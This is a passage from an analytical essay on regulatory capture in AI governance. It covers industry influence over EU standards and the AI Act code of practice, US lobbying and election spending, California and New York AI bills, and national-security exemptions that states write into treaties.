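The European Commission gave a different account in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. It had no official figures but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The reply did not include the number of respondents. Some of the "independents" may have been consultants, who do not have to name their clients publicly.

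Headcounts don't capture all of a company's influence. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch, and so send experts in several delegations. One anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands and made much the same point, and turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the work, explained that drafting often starts from an empty page. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft.

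The European Commission can still reject the finished standards and write its own specifications if they are inadequate. Seven of its officials observe the committee drafting the standards, and in February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found gaps. It also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, could not satisfy the AI Act because the two use different concepts of risk. These checks are evidence against industry capture so far, though they depend on officials who know enough to spot a weak draft.

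The Commission decided against applying its own conflict-of-interest rules to the committee because they would exclude the companies that build AI and lose their expertise. The need for that expertise is the main difficulty in using Article 5.3 as a model. Governments can reduce smoking without cigarette makers' help, but a regulator that excluded AI developers might write tests that do not work.

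Opening the committee's work to the public would be easier than excluding companies from it. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that important questions remained about public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and list of participants.

### Lobbying and its results

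Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table lists the channels of influence the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for instance by defining which risks matter | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
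| Funding and steering academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The social or technical standing of company leaders | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but the majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have all the data, much as the military does when a critic questions its strategy.

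The 17 interviews are a small sample, and they took place before any major AI law was in force in the United States or Europe. Industry's lobbying effort was also large by other measures from the period. The number of American lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

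Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure capture from news reports. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture in 100 stories about four events, the EU AI Act negotiations and three international summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation or harms the national interest were among the most common justifications. The count of 249 covers what journalists reported companies doing, and a news story rarely shows that a rule changed as a result. Many of these cases would therefore count only as attempts at capture by Wei and colleagues' definition.

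The negotiations over the AI Act are a clearer example of a company working through its government. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral would have benefited, and its adviser and co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister, had been lobbying for an exemption. The proposal failed, and the Act put extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers still had a chance to influence what those duties meant through a code of practice that explains how to meet them.

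Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accuses the largest companies of fighting hard against rules for the most advanced models while the EU's AI code of practice was being drafted. The Commission gave model providers separate workshops with the drafters. When the code appeared in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in full. Meta's refusal suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted, but the other companies may already have secured a code they could accept.

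### Elections and state laws

American developers and their investors also began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, launched in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised $125 million that year. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Early in 2026, Meta was reportedly planning to spend $65 million on state elections, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

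These early totals understate what the groups had spent by the November elections. They are large for political spending but small relative to the industry's revenue. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would take in $125 million in about 16 hours. The money also went to opposing sides, so some of the industry's spending offset the rest.

Donations are evidence of capture only once a law changes. The AI industry has done better in the states, but it lost one of its most important votes in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws.

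In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a replacement, SB 53, which became law that September. SB 53 lets the state fine developers for breaking their own safety frameworks and requires them to report serious incidents, but it dropped the shutdown requirement.

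Something similar happened in New York. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After negotiations with the governor, these fell to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support.

The companies supported weaker laws than those legislators first passed, which fits one of the two conditions for capture. Whether the public lost depends on how well the original bills would have worked, and some independent researchers also opposed SB 1047. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that a large company may also want to write its existing practices into law, because this requires little change from it and forces its competitors to match them.

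### The charge that caution protects incumbents

Some critics see the 2026 calls for slower AI development as regulatory capture. Fudenberg and Koh cite two of them, the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, for the warning that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI regulation to laws against alcohol, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because the laws removed legal competition. In its account, AI safety groups are the Baptists, who persuade lawmakers that AI is dangerous. The large companies are the bootleggers, who then shape the rules to raise their rivals' costs.

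The charge that regulation favours large companies is strongest against rules with a fixed cost. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million a year. A licence that only a few companies could obtain would be worse still.

A cap on training differs because it restricts the companies that can afford the largest runs, and a start-up that spends $5 million on training would never reach it. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews touched on using AI policy to limit competition, and one expert thought the idea of regulatory barriers to entry did not apply to training runs that cost a billion dollars. The cost of computing already keeps most newcomers out. The companies with the most reason to complain are those just behind the leaders, such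 as Meta or the Chinese developers, because a cap at the current frontier would let them catch up but never overtake.

Companies might also want to slow down for reasons other than excluding rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies gain from restraint when the risk of disaster is high enough, even though there are no newcomers to shut out.

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some of these accusations, including Andreessen Horowitz's. The firm invests in start-ups that would bear the cost of new rules, and it is one of the main funders of Leading the Future. But Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down also came with a request for tighter controls on Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Since both sides would profit from winning the argument, it is more useful to examine the proposed rule than their motives.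 A rule with a high threshold for model size and no limit on the number of licences would be difficult to use against newcomers.

Groups outside the industry can also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies whose incomes AI threatens, and who might use the regulator to block competition from machines.

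### The exemptions that states write for themselves

A company has to persuade somebody else to weaken a rule. A state at the negotiating table can simply write itself out.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting and presented identical texts in August 1967, when they already knew which countries would qualify. Five countries did, and India, which first tested in 1974, could never join as a nuclear power. The same five hold vetoes in the UN Security Council, which decides how to respond to breaches. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, according to Wasil and colleagues.

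States have also weakened treaties after signing them. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection anywhere in the country if it might threaten national security, a right the convention does not contain. The chemical companies had accepted inspectors by then, but the government kept the power to turn them away.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's member governments defended this exclusion by arguing that national security is their own responsibility under the EU treaties. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, also leaves out national defence and does not require countries to apply it to their national security work. During its drafting, the United States, acting on behalf of its companies, also pressed to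 limit the duties of private companies, and the final text lets each country decide how to regulate them.

Nobody has counted how often companies and states succeed in weakening international rules. Tobacco companies concealed their efforts, and the public learned of them only because courts released the files, whereas the exemptions states win are in the published treaties. Companies probably weaken rules more often, because there are more of them and every technical detail gives them another opportunity. But they mostly win higher thresholds, smaller fines or delays, which a later government can reverse. States exempt whole categories of activity, and other states usually accept this because the treaty would otherwise lose its most important members.

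Secrecy rules, conflict-of-interest checks and published drafts can limit a company's influence. They do little to limit a government's influence, because negotiators cannot exclude a government from talks on a treaty it has to sign.

The two kinds of influence also reinforce each other. The AI Act's military exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who builds it, so a company can avoid the law by selling to an army. If a cap on training had a similar exclusion, any developer with a defence contract could claim that its largest training run was military, as long as its government agreed.
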